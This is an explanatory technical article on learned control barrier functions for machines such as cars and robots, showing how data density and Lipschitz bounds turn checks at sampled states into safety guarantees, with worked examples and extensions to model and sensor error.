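# Data density and Lipschitz conditions as grounds for trusting a learned safety function on unseen states

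## What is a learned safety function, and why is passing every training point not enough?

A learned safety function, often a neural network, assigns a number to every state of a machine such as a car, a drone or a robot arm. The number is zero or positive where the machine counts as safe and negative elsewhere, and a controller relies on it to choose actions that keep the machine out of danger. Engineers fit the function to data from a finite number of states, but the machine can reach infinitely many, so the function also has to be right at states that nobody recorded.

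Control theory offers one reason to trust a learned safety function on unseen states. If the data points are close enough together, and the relevant quantities cannot change too quickly between them, then checking the function at the data points is enough to verify it at every state near them. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) gave what they believe to be the first results of this kind for control barrier functions, the type of safety function discussed here.

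### A car in its lane

Take a car that must keep its lane. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, describe its sideways motion with four numbers: the distance from the centre of the lane, the sideways speed, the angle between the car and the road, and the rate at which the car turns. Together these four numbers are the state, written x, and their count is n, here 4. The control input u is the steering angle of the front wheels, which Xu and colleagues limit to 0.06 radians (about 3.5 degrees). The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes:

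ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is that rate when the input is zero, and g(x) is how much each unit of input changes it.

The geometric safe set S contains the states that meet the requirements. For this car, the main requirement is to stay within 0.9 metres of the centre of the lane. Membership of S is a poor guide to safety, because a car 0.85 metres from the centre and drifting outward at 1 metre per second is still in S but will leave it in about a twentieth of a second whatever the steering does. The engineer needs a smaller set inside S in which the car can stay forever. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it.

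Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give a formula that picks out such a set. For a car drifting to the right, with distance y measured to the right, it reads

h(x) = d − y − v²/(2a)

where d is the distance from the centre to the edge of the permitted strip, v is the sideways speed and a is the greatest sideways acceleration available. The last term is a braking distance, the room that the car needs to stop its drift. Suppose d is 0.9 metres and a is 2 metres per second squared. A car drifting at 1 metre per second needs 0.25 metres to stop. At y = 0.6 the function gives 0.05, and the car can still recover. At y = 0.7 it gives −0.05: the car is 20 centimetres inside the line and already too late. The states where h is zero or positive form the certified set C.

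### The barrier condition

A function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if, at every state in its domain, some allowed input u satisfies

⟨∇h(x), f(x) + g(x)u⟩ ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbol ∇h(x) is the gradient of h, the list of its slopes in each of the n directions. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. By the chain rule, the whole left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. On the right, α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0, and the engineer chooses it. Moving everything to one side gives the barrier condition q, which must be zero or positive:

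q(x, u) = ⟨∇h(x), f(x) + g(x)u⟩ + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Deep inside C, where h is large, the condition allows h to fall quickly. Near the edge h can fall only slowly, and at the edge, where h = 0, it cannot fall at all. The simplest choice, α(h) = ch with a positive constant c, shows why this keeps the system in C. The condition is then ḣ ≥ −ch, where ḣ is the rate of change of h. The product of h and e^(ct) therefore never decreases with time, so h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−ct). If h starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative. Ames and colleagues state the result for general α, provided that the gradient of h does not vanish on the edge of C and that the controller's output varies smoothly enough with the state. Outside C, where h is negative, the right side of the condition is positive, so h must rise, and a system that noise has pushed out moves back towards the set.

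The lane formula passes this test. As the car drifts right, h changes at the rate −v − (v/a)v̇, where v̇ is the sideways acceleration. Steering back as hard as possible makes v̇ equal to −a, so the two terms cancel and h stays constant, which satisfies the condition wherever h ≥ 0. The more obvious candidate, the distance to the line h = d − y, describes the safety requirement exactly but is not a CBF. Its rate of change is −v whatever the driver does, because steering changes the sideways speed first and the position only later. A car drifting right at the line therefore has no input that meets the condition.

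### Correcting a controller

Once a valid h exists, it can serve as a safety filter for a controller that has no safety guarantee. The controller computes an input k(x), and the filter selects the input closest to k(x) that satisfies q(x, u) ≥ 0. If k(x) already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Because u enters the condition linearly, finding the closest such input is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) develops the method with cruise control and lane keeping as examples, and Xu and colleagues point out that a car maker could add it to a steering controller it already has.

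Ames and colleagues describe a test on a rebuilt Segway, a two-wheeled machine that falls over unless its motors balance it. The filter was meant to keep its tilt within 15 degrees of upright. When the experimenters commanded tilts beyond that limit, the machine stayed within it only with the filter on. They also kicked the machine, and it fell only when the filter was off. The onboard computer solved the program in 0.4 milliseconds on average.

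The filter's safety depends on h. If h is positive at a state from which no input can save the machine, the filter won't intervene until too late. The filter also fails where no allowed input satisfies the barrier condition, because the program then has no solution and the filter has no safe input to return.

### Why engineers learn h from data

Finding h is the hard part. The lane formula works because the physics of stopping a sideways drift is simple, but few machines have such simple physics. For the Segway, the experimenters computed the safe set on a grid with 75 points along each of three state variables, about 420,000 points, and then fitted a polynomial to it. With 75 points per variable, the grid would have about 32 million points for the lane-keeping car's four variables, and 178 billion for two aircraft, each with a position in the plane and a heading.

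Sum-of-squares programming avoids the grid. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials can never be negative, so finding such a decomposition proves an inequality for all states at once. The method needs polynomial dynamics, and the search is hard because the unknown h multiplies the unknown controller. Xu and colleagues, who built their lane-keeping function this way, had to alternate between improving the controller with h fixed and improving h with the controller fixed. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, call the lack of systematic ways to construct control barrier functions one of the main bottlenecks in using them, and add that sum-of-squares methods scale poorly and leave available data unused.

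Data on safe behaviour, by contrast, are often easy to get. Expert demonstrations are pairs of state (or sensor measurement) and control input, recorded while an expert, such as a human driver or a well-tuned controller, operates the system safely. For a collision-avoidance problem with two aircraft, Robey and colleagues collected demonstrations from an existing safe controller, which they ran from 400 random starting positions, and from people steering the aircraft in a browser game. The recorded input matters as much as the state because the barrier condition requires that some allowed input works, and the expert's input is a ready candidate. Good demonstrations also include recoveries, because a driver who never strays from the centre of the lane provides little evidence about how to get back to it.

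Training then adjusts h until three conditions hold at the data points. The value of h must be positive at demonstrated states, except those too near the edge of the data. It must be negative at a surrounding layer of points that the engineers label unsafe. Finally, q must be positive at each demonstrated pair of state and input.

### Passing at every sample and failing between two of them

Even if every data point passes, this does not show that the learned function is a CBF, because the definition's conditions must hold at every state in a region. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) names as a central difficulty of the field that finite data cannot cover the uncountably many states to which these conditions apply.

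A one-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. The state is a single number between 0 and 6, with a data point at each whole number. The vertical axis shows the value of q, with some suitable input at each state.

```
  0.5 o-------o-------o-------o       o-------o-------o
 0.25                          \     /
  0.0 ..........................\.../..................
-0.25                            \ /
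 -0.5                             v
      0       1       2       3       4       5       6
```

The function q equals 0.5 at all seven data points, but between 3 and 4 it drops to −0.5, and the condition fails from 3.25 to 3.75. This dip can't be detected from the seven values, because a constant function would produce the same ones. Adding more points doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a narrower dip can fit into any remaining gap.

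A limit on slope does help. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. The dip falls by 1 over a distance of 0.5, so it requires L to be at least 2. If we can prove from the formula for q, rather than from the seven samples, that L is at most 1, the dip is impossible.

The argument uses two more quantities. The data points form an ε-net of a region if every state in the region lies within distance ε of at least one of them. Here ε is 0.5, half the gap, and its name is the covering radius. The margin γ is the amount by which the condition must hold at each data point, also 0.5 here. Start at any state x and go to the nearest data point. There q is at least γ, and on the way back to x it can lose at most Lε. So

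q(x) ≥ γ − Lε

and the condition holds at every state in the region as long as ε is no larger than γ/L. With L = 1 the bound is exactly zero, which is just enough. With L = 2 it is −0.5, and that is precisely how low the curve in the picture goes. An engineer facing L = 2 could halve the covering radius by placing points every half unit, and one of them would land on 3.5 and expose the failure. Otherwise training would have to produce a function that clears a margin of 1. For the car, distance between four-number states replaces distance along a line, and the inequality stays the same; the full theorem has to apply it to h as well as to q.

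Failures between data points occur in practice, and several methods search for them during training. In *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026), a network first learns a related kind of safety function from sampled states. A solver then looks for any state in the whole region that breaks the conditions. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the network trains again. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) uses the same loop, but searches with a grid and a Lipschitz constant. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that FOSSIL, an established tool of this type, often needs many rounds, each with up to 1,000 passes of training. The first candidate was therefore often invalid, though some of those rounds may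 reflect poor fitting rather than failures between samples. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, still count validity under function approximation as an open problem for Lyapunov functions, which certify stability as barrier functions certify safety.

### Proved, probable and observed

People make claims of very different strength about a learned safety function, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

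If L is correct and the data form an ε-net of the region, the inequality above supports a claim about every state in it, without even rare exceptions. Either premise can be wrong, and the claim then loses its support.

A statistical guarantee concerns a state drawn at random. It specifies a violation probability, which is the chance that a newly drawn state breaks the condition, and a confidence, which is the chance, over the draw of the data set, that the guarantee is true. Such a guarantee does not necessarily require a Lipschitz constant, but as Samari and colleagues stress, it cannot exclude rare and possibly critical failures. The function in the picture breaks the condition on a twelfth of its range, so the claim that at most 10% of uniformly drawn states violate the condition would still be true.

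Test results are weaker still without a statistical bound. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. If the bad states make up a fraction p of the range, N independent uniform draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 0.001, a thousand draws all miss the bad states about 37% of the time.

Robey and colleagues checked the conditions on margin, spacing and slope for a two-dimensional test system, which proves that their learned h is valid on a ring-shaped region around the demonstrations. When they started the system well outside that ring, it still moved back to the certified set in the runs they show. They take this as a sign that the smoothness they imposed in training carries over to unfamiliar states, which may well be true, although the proof covers only the ring.

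## How do dense data and a Lipschitz constant turn finitely many checks into a guarantee?

The inequality q(x) ≥ γ − Lε extends a condition from a data point to the states near it. A full guarantee must extend the condition on h in the same way, and it must be limited to a region, because no finite data set comes close to every state a machine might reach. Robey and colleagues do both in a theorem for machines whose dynamics f and g the engineer knows exactly. Errors in the model or the sensors require extra margin. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) call this approach, ε-net coverage, arguably the most popular way to get a deterministic guarantee in one pass, without alternating between a learner and a verifier.

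### Building the regions from the data

The data are a list of demonstrated pairs (x_i, u_i), with every state x_i strictly inside the geometric safe set S. The covered region D is the union of the balls of radius ε around these states, without the union's outer edge. D must lie inside S, so if a demonstration comes close to the edge of S, the engineer shrinks ε or drops the point.

The data form an ε-net of D by construction, even if there are only ten data points. Density matters because it affects the shape of D. With sparse demonstrations, D consists of separate balls, and a moving machine leaves its ball almost at once. The balls must overlap for D to become a region that the machine can travel through and remain in.

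The layer N consists of the states outside D that lie within σ of its edge. D does not include its own edge, so the edge belongs to N. Engineers label N unsafe because the data contain no evidence about its states, though many of them may be safe. If h is negative on all of N, the system cannot leave D without h first turning negative, which the barrier condition prevents. The sample points in N need no control input, so a computer can place them on a grid or at random without anyone driving the machine there.

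The edge of a union of balls is hard to describe in many dimensions, so Lindemann and colleagues (2021) relabel the outermost demonstrations themselves as unsafe. They identify these as the data points that are among the nearest neighbours of few other data points. As a result, some safe demonstrations no longer serve as safe examples.

The certified set C now includes only states in D or N, because training places no condition on h elsewhere. Outside D and N, h may well be positive at states that nobody has examined.

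### From the data points to the states between them

Start with the fence. Choose points in N so that every state of N is within a distance ε_N of one of them, and train h to be at most −γ_unsafe at each. Let L_h be a Lipschitz constant of h. For any state x in N, with x_i the nearest chosen point,

h(x) ≤ h(x_i) + L_h‖x − x_i‖ ≤ −γ_unsafe + L_h ε_N

and the right side is negative whenever ε_N < γ_unsafe/L_h. Then no state of N is in C, so C lies inside D, which lies inside S.

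A function that is negative everywhere would pass this test and certify nothing. Training therefore also requires h ≥ γ_safe at a selection of demonstrated states some way in from the fence. Call the union of the ε-balls around them the inner region, D_in. The same argument with the signs reversed gives, for any x in D_in,

h(x) ≥ γ_safe − L_h ε

which is zero or positive if ε ≤ γ_safe/L_h. So C contains at least D_in, which gives it a guaranteed minimum size.

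What remains is the barrier condition, and it has to hold on all of D. Training requires q(x_i, u_i) ≥ γ_dyn at every demonstrated pair. For x in D, take the nearest demonstration and keep its input u_i fixed:

q(x, u_i) ≥ γ_dyn − L_q ε

where L_q limits how fast q changes with the state while the input stays at u_i. If ε ≤ γ_dyn/L_q, every state in D has an input that satisfies the barrier condition. The theorem of Robey and colleagues collects these results: D_in ⊆ C ⊂ D ⊆ S, and h is a valid control barrier function on D.

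Each ratio γ/L in these conditions is a length, the distance over which the function could lose its margin. A large margin is not evidence on its own, because multiplying h by ten makes both its margins and its slope ten times larger. The same is true of q if α is linear, so the ratios do not change.

The Lipschitz constants can also be local. The proof at x uses only the slope of h or q in the ball around the nearest data point, so steepness in one part of D does not require dense data elsewhere. Margins can vary from point to point for the same reason. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses this flexibility to split the region into segments, each with its own covering radius.

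In *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data*, Lindemann, Hu and colleagues (2020) prove that a valid h keeps the system in C under any continuous controller whose inputs satisfy the barrier condition. The argument generalizes the one for α(h) = ch by replacing h(0)e^(−ct) with the solution v of v̇ = −α(v) with v(0) = h(0). The proof does not need the gradient of h to be nonzero on the boundary of C, but it does need C to be closed and bounded for the result to hold for all time. The construction meets this requirement because a finite union of balls is bounded and h is strictly negative on the boundary of D.

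The conditions above give a guarantee only for systems that start in C. They do not establish Robey and colleagues' further claim that some allowed controller can also keep the system in D as a whole. At a state in D but outside C, the barrier condition forces h to rise, but the system can move sideways while h rises from, say, −0.2 to −0.1, and leave D at a point where h is −0.1.

### Why a nearby state can use the expert's input

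The bound on q takes an input the expert chose at x_i and applies it at a state x the expert never visited. This is valid because any allowed input that works at x is enough, even if an expert would have chosen a different one there. Suppose a driver corrects a drift of 0.30 metres per second with a certain steering angle. At 0.31 metres per second that angle is still available, and if it satisfied the condition with some margin at 0.30, it will probably still satisfy it.

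How much room it needs depends on L_q. Write F(x) = f(x) + g(x)u_i for the motion under the borrowed input. Between x_i and x, the inner product ⟨∇h, F⟩ can change because the gradient of h changes or because the motion does. Adding the change in α(h) gives

L_q ≤ L_∇ B + L_h L_F + L_α L_h

Here L_∇ is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, B is an upper bound on the size of F, and L_F and L_α are Lipschitz constants of F and α. The first term is why Robey and colleagues ask for an h with two continuous derivatives. It also makes a fast machine, for which B is large, need denser data or a larger margin than a slow one with an equally curved h.

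In operation the safety filter is free to ignore u_i, which only proves that its search has a solution.

Relying on demonstrated inputs can make the condition needlessly strict, because an expert who steers gently may leave q small or negative at a state where hard steering would have satisfied it easily. Lindemann and colleagues point out in their hybrid paper that for simple input limits one can compute the best input directly. If the allowed inputs are all those with norm at most 1, the largest value of ⟨∇h, g(x)u⟩ is the dual norm of g(x)ᵀ∇h, and the condition no longer depends on the recorded input. The demonstrations are still evidence that a safe action exists, and so that a suitable h can probably be found. When the condition does use recorded inputs, recoveries are the most valuable demonstrations, because they raise q without making h steeper.

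The same paper applies the argument to hybrid systems, whose state sometimes jumps, as a walking robot's does when its foot strikes the ground. At a jump, some allowed input must make h zero or positive immediately afterwards, because there is no rate of change to control. The value of h after the jump is again a Lipschitz function of the state before it, so a separate margin and a separate net of data points cover this requirement.

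### Where the margins collide

It would be natural to require h ≥ γ_safe at every demonstrated state, including the outermost. But some demonstrated state is within ε + ε_N of a point labelled unsafe, and between the two h would have to fall by γ_safe + γ_unsafe. So

L_h ≥ (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/(ε + ε_N)

The conditions on h require L_h to be at most γ_safe/ε and less than γ_unsafe/ε_N. The fraction on the right above always lies between those two limits (or equals both), so it can never satisfy both conditions. Robey and colleagues write that the constraints may be incompatible. They are certain to be incompatible if both conditions on h must hold over all of D, because no continuous function can be zero or positive throughout D and negative on its edge. Collecting more data does not help, because the distance between the outermost safe point and the nearest unsafe one shrinks along with the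 covering radii.

Their remedy is a buffer. The engineer settles on a slope L_h below γ_unsafe/ε_N and requires h ≥ γ_safe only at demonstrated states whose distance from every unsafe point is at least

(γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L_h

Over that distance, h can fall from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe without exceeding the allowed slope. The edge of C then lies somewhere inside the buffer, so C excludes the buffer states beyond it, even though an expert operated safely there. A smoother h needs a wider buffer and may leave a smaller C. q must still clear its margin at the demonstrations in the buffer. Otherwise, the barrier condition would have no support around the edge of C, where it matters most.

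### The training problem

These requirements make up an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖h‖ subject to

- h(x_i) ≥ γ_safe at demonstrated states outside the buffer
- h(x_i) ≤ −γ_unsafe at the chosen points of N
- q(x_i, u_i) ≥ γ_dyn at all demonstrated pairs
- local Lipschitz constants of h and q no larger than L_h and L_q

The Lipschitz limits are hard to enforce during training. Robey and colleagues train without them, then compute the resulting h's Lipschitz constants and check the theorem's conditions. If a condition fails, they change the margins or the target slopes and train again. This is somewhat circular, because the width of the buffer depends on a slope that is unknown until training ends.

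Without the Lipschitz limits, the problem is convex if α is linear and h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, with only the weights θ left to learn. Then h, its gradient and q are all linear in θ, so every remaining constraint is a linear inequality and a standard solver finds the globally best weights. The fixed functions can be random Fourier features, which are cosines with randomly drawn frequencies and phases. A weighted sum of enough of them can approximate a very wide class of functions.

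A neural network is not linear in its weights, so the problem loses its convexity. Robey and colleagues then replace the constraints with penalties:

‖θ‖² + λ_s Σ [γ_safe − h(x_i)]₊ + λ_u Σ [h(x_i) + γ_unsafe]₊ + λ_d Σ [γ_dyn − q(x_i, u_i)]₊

The bracket [r]₊ equals r when r is positive and zero otherwise, so a point adds nothing to the loss once it meets its margin. The sums run over the same three sets of points as the constraints, and the λs weight the sums. Ordinary gradient descent can reduce this loss but is not guaranteed to bring every penalty to zero, so a trained network may still miss its margin at some points. The theorem does not apply until someone has checked that every point meets its margin.

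Strong and colleagues avoid checking afterwards by building the allowance for unseen states into the constraints. They work in discrete time, where the state moves in steps. They join the sampled states into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions, and let h be linear on each. Converted to the sign used here, their condition at every corner x of a triangle is

h(x⁺) > γ_i h(x) + b L_g c_i

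where x⁺ is the next state, γ_i is a non-negative factor chosen for that triangle, b limits the slope of h, L_g is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, and c_i is the greatest distance between corners, counting differences in input as well as state. Inside a triangle, h(x) follows exactly from its values at the corners, so the allowance has to cover only the uncertainty about h(x⁺). Strong and colleagues say that this needs less dense data than an ε-net. Their demonstrations are on two-dimensional systems.

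### A worked example in the plane

Robey and colleagues test their conditions on a system with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + (x₁² + 1)u₁

ẋ₂ = −x₂ + (x₂² + 1)u₂

The safe set S requires both variables to be at most 1. The demonstrations come from a controller that follows circles around the origin and short radial paths on either side of them. A safety filter protects the controller throughout. The training constraints depend on distance from the origin.

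```
 distance from origin    data                     requirement
 0.1                     points labelled unsafe   h <= -0.3
 0.1333 to 0.2333        radial demonstrations    q >= 0.01
 0.2666, 0.3, 0.3333     circles, 80 points each  h >= 0.1, q >= 0.01
 0.3666 to 0.4666        radial demonstrations    q >= 0.01
 0.5                     points labelled unsafe   h <= -0.3
```

The covering radius is ε = 0.01666 on D and ε_N = 0.0333 on N. With 200 random Fourier features and α(h) = h, the training problem is convex.

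The stated margins put limits on the slopes:

| Claim | Condition | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|
| h < 0 on N | L_h < 0.3/0.0333 | L_h < 9 |
| h ≥ 0 on D_in | L_h ≤ 0.1/0.01666 | L_h ≤ 6 |
| q ≥ 0 on D | L_q ≤ 0.01/0.01666 | L_q ≤ 0.6 |

L_h also has a lower limit. Between the circle at 0.3333 and the unsafe points at 0.5, h has to drop by 0.4 over a distance of 0.1667, which takes a slope of at least 2.4. A single L_h that meets the stated margins must therefore lie between about 2.4 and 6. Without the buffer, no L_h would meet them, because the outermost demonstrations are only 0.0334 from the unsafe circle, and a drop of 0.4 over that distance needs a slope of about 12, which is above the limit of 6.

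The buffer takes up most of D here. D is roughly a ring from 0.117 to 0.483, while the inner region runs only from 0.25 to 0.35, about 27% of the ring's area. The actual C may be much larger, but the theorem guarantees only that 27% in advance.

Robey and colleagues do not apply the tabulated limits directly. They compute a slack at each data point from the values that h and q actually take there:

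- h(x_i) − L_h(x_i)ε, which must be positive for the demonstrated states on the circles
- q(x_i, u_i) − L_q(x_i)ε, which must be positive at every demonstrated pair
- h(x_i) + L_h(x_i)ε_N, which must be negative for the unsafe points

Using the actual value at each data point instead of the margin is sound, because the proof uses the margin only as a lower limit on that value. It is also often much less demanding. The difference is large for q. A limit of 0.6 on L_q looks hard to meet, but the slacks for q are plotted on a scale up to 2, which is 200 times the stated margin of 0.01. All the slacks have the required sign.

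The value ε = 0.01666 is half the gap between neighbouring circles, so it doesn't allow for the gaps between neighbouring points on the same circle. If the 80 points sit at the same angles on each circle, a state midway between four of them on the two outer circles is about 0.0206 from the nearest, so the balls leave small holes in the ring. Strictly, the edges of those holes belong to N, where h should be negative, but training raises h all around them. Increasing ε to 0.0206 closes the holes and narrows the window for L_h to between 2.4 and about 4.9. The correction is modest, and the slacks may well be large enough to allow for it.

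### Is the slope at a point enough?

A more serious gap is in how Robey and colleagues obtain the local constants for this check. They use the size of the gradient of h, or of q, at each data point, which measures the slope at that point only. But their proof depends on their definition of L_h(x_i), which takes the steepest slope anywhere in the ball around x_i. (The definition uses a ball of radius ε, which is too small for the points of N, which need radius ε_N. In the 2021 paper, Lindemann and colleagues match each ball's radius to its net.)

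Consider q(x) = 0.5 cos(2πx), with a data point at every whole number and ε = 0.5. At each data point q equals 0.5 and its slope is zero, so the computed slack is 0.5 and the check passes. But the condition fails halfway between the data points, where q is −0.5.

A bound on second derivatives repairs the check. If M limits the curvature of h in the ball, meaning the size of its matrix of second derivatives, then Taylor's theorem gives, for every x in the ball,

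h(x) ≥ h(x_i) − ‖∇h(x_i)‖ε − Mε²/2

The slack must therefore exceed Mε²/2 on D_in and be below −Mε_N²/2 on N. For the cosine, the same correction applied to q uses a curvature of about 20, which subtracts 2.5 from the slack and reveals the failure. The correction scales with the square of ε, so it shrinks quickly as the data get denser.

A rough calculation suggests that the correction need not change the verdict on h in the planar example. A parabolic ridge centred on the circle at 0.3 that only just meets the stated margins on the outer side has a curvature of about 21 and a slope of about 4.1 at the unsafe circle. The slack there is −0.163, and the correction is only 0.011. At the circle at 0.3333, the slack is 0.089 and the correction is 0.003. An h shaped like this would pass the corrected check easily.

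Proving it for the learned h is another matter. Robey and colleagues do derive a limit on the curvature of a sum of random Fourier features, though the check they report does not use it:

M ≤ √(2/ℓ) · ‖θ‖_∞ · ‖W‖²

Here ℓ is the number of features, ‖θ‖_∞ is the largest weight and ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix of frequencies. In the conference version of the paper, Robey and colleagues plot level sets on which the learned h falls to −210 away from the data. With 200 features, none larger than 0.1, h can reach that value only if at least one weight is 10.5 or more. For frequencies drawn as in the example, the limit on M is then roughly 300 or higher. The correction is therefore at least 0.17 on N and 0.04 on D_in, which is about half of the stated margins, and the gradient terms reduce the margins further. The formula probably greatly overestimates the curvature inside the ring, but a proof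 would need a sharper bound. For q, the proof would also need third derivatives of h, because q already contains the first.

The learned function in the example very likely satisfies the theorem's conditions, but the published check leaves a small gap that a careful bound on curvature could close. Good bounds on slope and curvature are harder to get for neural networks.

### Between the demonstrations, and no farther

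The data define D, so the theorem covers states between demonstrations but not parts of S that no expert visited. Increasing ε enlarges D, but each condition caps ε at a margin divided by a slope, and beyond that cap the proof fails throughout D. Only new demonstrations, or an h with a higher ratio of margin to slope, can extend the guarantee further.

The planar example shows how local the result is. S extends without limit to the left and downwards, whereas D is a ring less than one unit across that excludes the origin. With zero input, the system drifts safely to the origin and stays there, yet the method puts unsafe labels on a circle around the origin because no demonstration went inside. Robey and colleagues offer a partial remedy for such holes. If every path from the hole out of S passes through C, the labels inside the hole are unnecessary, because the system must enter C before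 it can become unsafe.

A positive value of h shows that the current state belongs to C only if the state is also in D, which the engineer can test by measuring the state's distance to the nearest demonstrated state. If the distance is ε or more, h still returns a number and the filter can still compute an input from it, but the theorem does not apply to either.

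## What must be added when the dynamics and the sensors are known only approximately?

The theorem of Robey and colleagues assumes that the dynamics and the current state are known exactly. Neither is known exactly in a car, because tyre grip changes with the weather and software has to estimate the car's position from camera images. Lindemann and colleagues extended the theorem to this situation in a 2021 preprint, with a journal version in 2024. They call the new kind of safety function a robust output control barrier function, where "output" is control engineers' term for what the sensors measure. Its validity depends on the density of the data, Lipschitz constants, and bounds on the models' errors and on change over time.

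### Three error bounds

The system is now

ẋ = F(x, t) + G(x, t)u

y = Y(x)

F and G take the place of f and g and may vary with the time t. The letter y, which was the car's position in the lane formula, now stands for the sensor measurement, and Y is the map from states to measurements. The engineer has only models F̂ and Ĝ of the dynamics and an estimator X̂, which computes a state from a measurement. Each has an error bound:

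- Δ_F limits the size of F̂ − F
- Δ_G limits the size of Ĝ − G
- Δ_X limits the distance between the estimate X̂(y) and the true state

The bounds may differ from state to state, but each must cover the worst case, because the proof relies on them at every state the system might reach.

Δ_X can be small only if the measurement determines the state. If two states produce the same measurement, X̂ returns the same estimate for both, so its error for at least one of them is at least half the distance between them. A single photograph can show where a car is but not how fast it is drifting, so the estimator needs a sequence of images or a separate speed sensor.

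### The cost of an inexact model

The engineer can compute the rate at which h changes under the model, ⟨∇h, F̂ + Ĝu⟩. The true rate differs from it by the inner product of ∇h with an error vector, whose size is at most Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖. By Hölder's inequality, an inner product is never larger than the product of the two sizes (with the gradient measured in the dual norm). Subtracting that worst case gives

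B(x, t, u) = ⟨∇h(x), F̂ + Ĝu⟩ + α(h(x)) − ‖∇h(x)‖(Δ_F + Δ_G‖u‖)

If B is zero or positive, the original barrier condition holds for every F and G within the bounds. Δ_G is multiplied by ‖u‖ because an error in the effect of steering matters more when the car steers hard.

The lane formula shows how this affects a safety function. Suppose the maximum sideways acceleration a, previously taken as exactly 2 metres per second squared, may be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1. For a car drifting at 1 metre per second, full steering previously held h constant. Now h may fall by 0.05 per second, so the condition fails at the edge of C. The engineer can fix this by using 1.9 instead of 2 in the formula. The braking distance then grows from 25 to 26.3 centimetres, C shrinks a little, and the condition holds again.

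A single bound on the length of the whole error vector is cruder. With Δ_F = 0.1 it would subtract 0.112 instead of 0.05, because it also allows for error in the rate at which position changes, even though that rate must equal the sideways speed.

### The cost of an inexact state estimate

The controller can evaluate B only at the estimate, and the true state x may be anywhere within Δ_X of it. This is the problem of the data point and its unvisited neighbour again, with Δ_X in the role of ε. If Lip_B limits how fast B changes with the state while u stays fixed, then

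B(x, t, u) ≥ B(X̂(y), t, u) − Lip_B Δ_X

so the robust barrier condition is

q(y, t, u) = B(X̂(y), t, u) − Lip_B Δ_X ≥ 0

A model error changes the motion at a given state, so the margin needed to cover it depends only on the slope of h at that state. A sensor error changes the state at which the engineer evaluates everything in B, including the gradient of h, the models and α(h). The margin for a sensor error therefore depends on the Lipschitz constant of B, and so also on the curvature of h.

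In their first theorem, Lindemann and colleagues prove that a continuous controller whose inputs satisfy this condition keeps the true state in C, and for all time if C is closed and bounded. The two subtractions imply ḣ ≥ −α(h) for the real system, and the rest of the proof is the same as before. The true initial state must be in C, but the controller has only an estimate of it. If h at that estimate is at least L_h Δ_X, the true state is in C.

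Lip_B depends on h, which is not known until training ends. The preprint therefore replaces Lip_B in q with an expression of the form L₁ + L₂‖u‖⋆ + L₃‖u‖, where ‖u‖⋆ is the dual norm and the three constants are fixed in advance. After training, the engineer has to check that the constants were large enough. The training problem remains convex if it was convex before, because the size of the gradient is a convex function of the weights.

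The sensor term follows the measurement-robust control barrier function in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020). The factor ‖u‖ turns the safety filter's quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder but which standard solvers also handle. With steering as the only input, it remains a quadratic program. Dean and colleagues put no limit on the input, so in their analysis a large enough input can satisfy the condition wherever its effect on h outweighs the possible error in that effect. This argument does not apply to a car whose front wheels turn by at most 0.06 radians. Lindemann and colleagues instead use the experts' recorded inputs, which are within the limits.

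### A net of measurements

Because q is now a function of the measurement, the covering argument has to be about measurements too. The covered region D is the union of balls of radius ε around the estimates X̂(y_i) from the demonstrations. Take any state x in D, with measurement y. Some estimate X̂(y_i) is within ε of x. The true state at that demonstration is within Δ_X of the estimate, and so within ε + Δ_X of x. If Lip_Y is a Lipschitz constant of the measurement map, then

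‖y − y_i‖ ≤ Lip_Y(ε + Δ_X)

The right side is the covering radius in measurement space, and Δ_X here means the largest value of Δ_X. Lindemann and colleagues take this maximum over measurements from D, but it should also include the demonstrations, whose true states may lie just outside D.

The demonstration took place at one moment, t_i, and the condition must hold at every later time as well. Data cannot cover time as they cover D, because demonstrations end and the guarantee does not. Lindemann and colleagues instead assume a bound, Bnd_q, on how much q can differ between any two times when the measurement and the input stay the same. If nothing in the system depends on time, Bnd_q is zero. Otherwise it comes off the margin:

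q(y, t, u_i) ≥ γ_dyn − Bnd_q − Lip_q Lip_Y(ε + Δ_X)

Here Lip_q limits how fast q changes with the measurement. So every measurement from D has an allowed input that satisfies the robust condition, at all times, if

Lip_Y(ε + Δ_X) ≤ (γ_dyn − Bnd_q)/Lip_q

The conditions on h do not change, because h is still a function of the true state. By the second theorem, if these conditions and the new inequality all hold, and the value used in place of Lip_B is large enough, then h is a robust output control barrier function and D_in ⊆ C ⊆ S as before.

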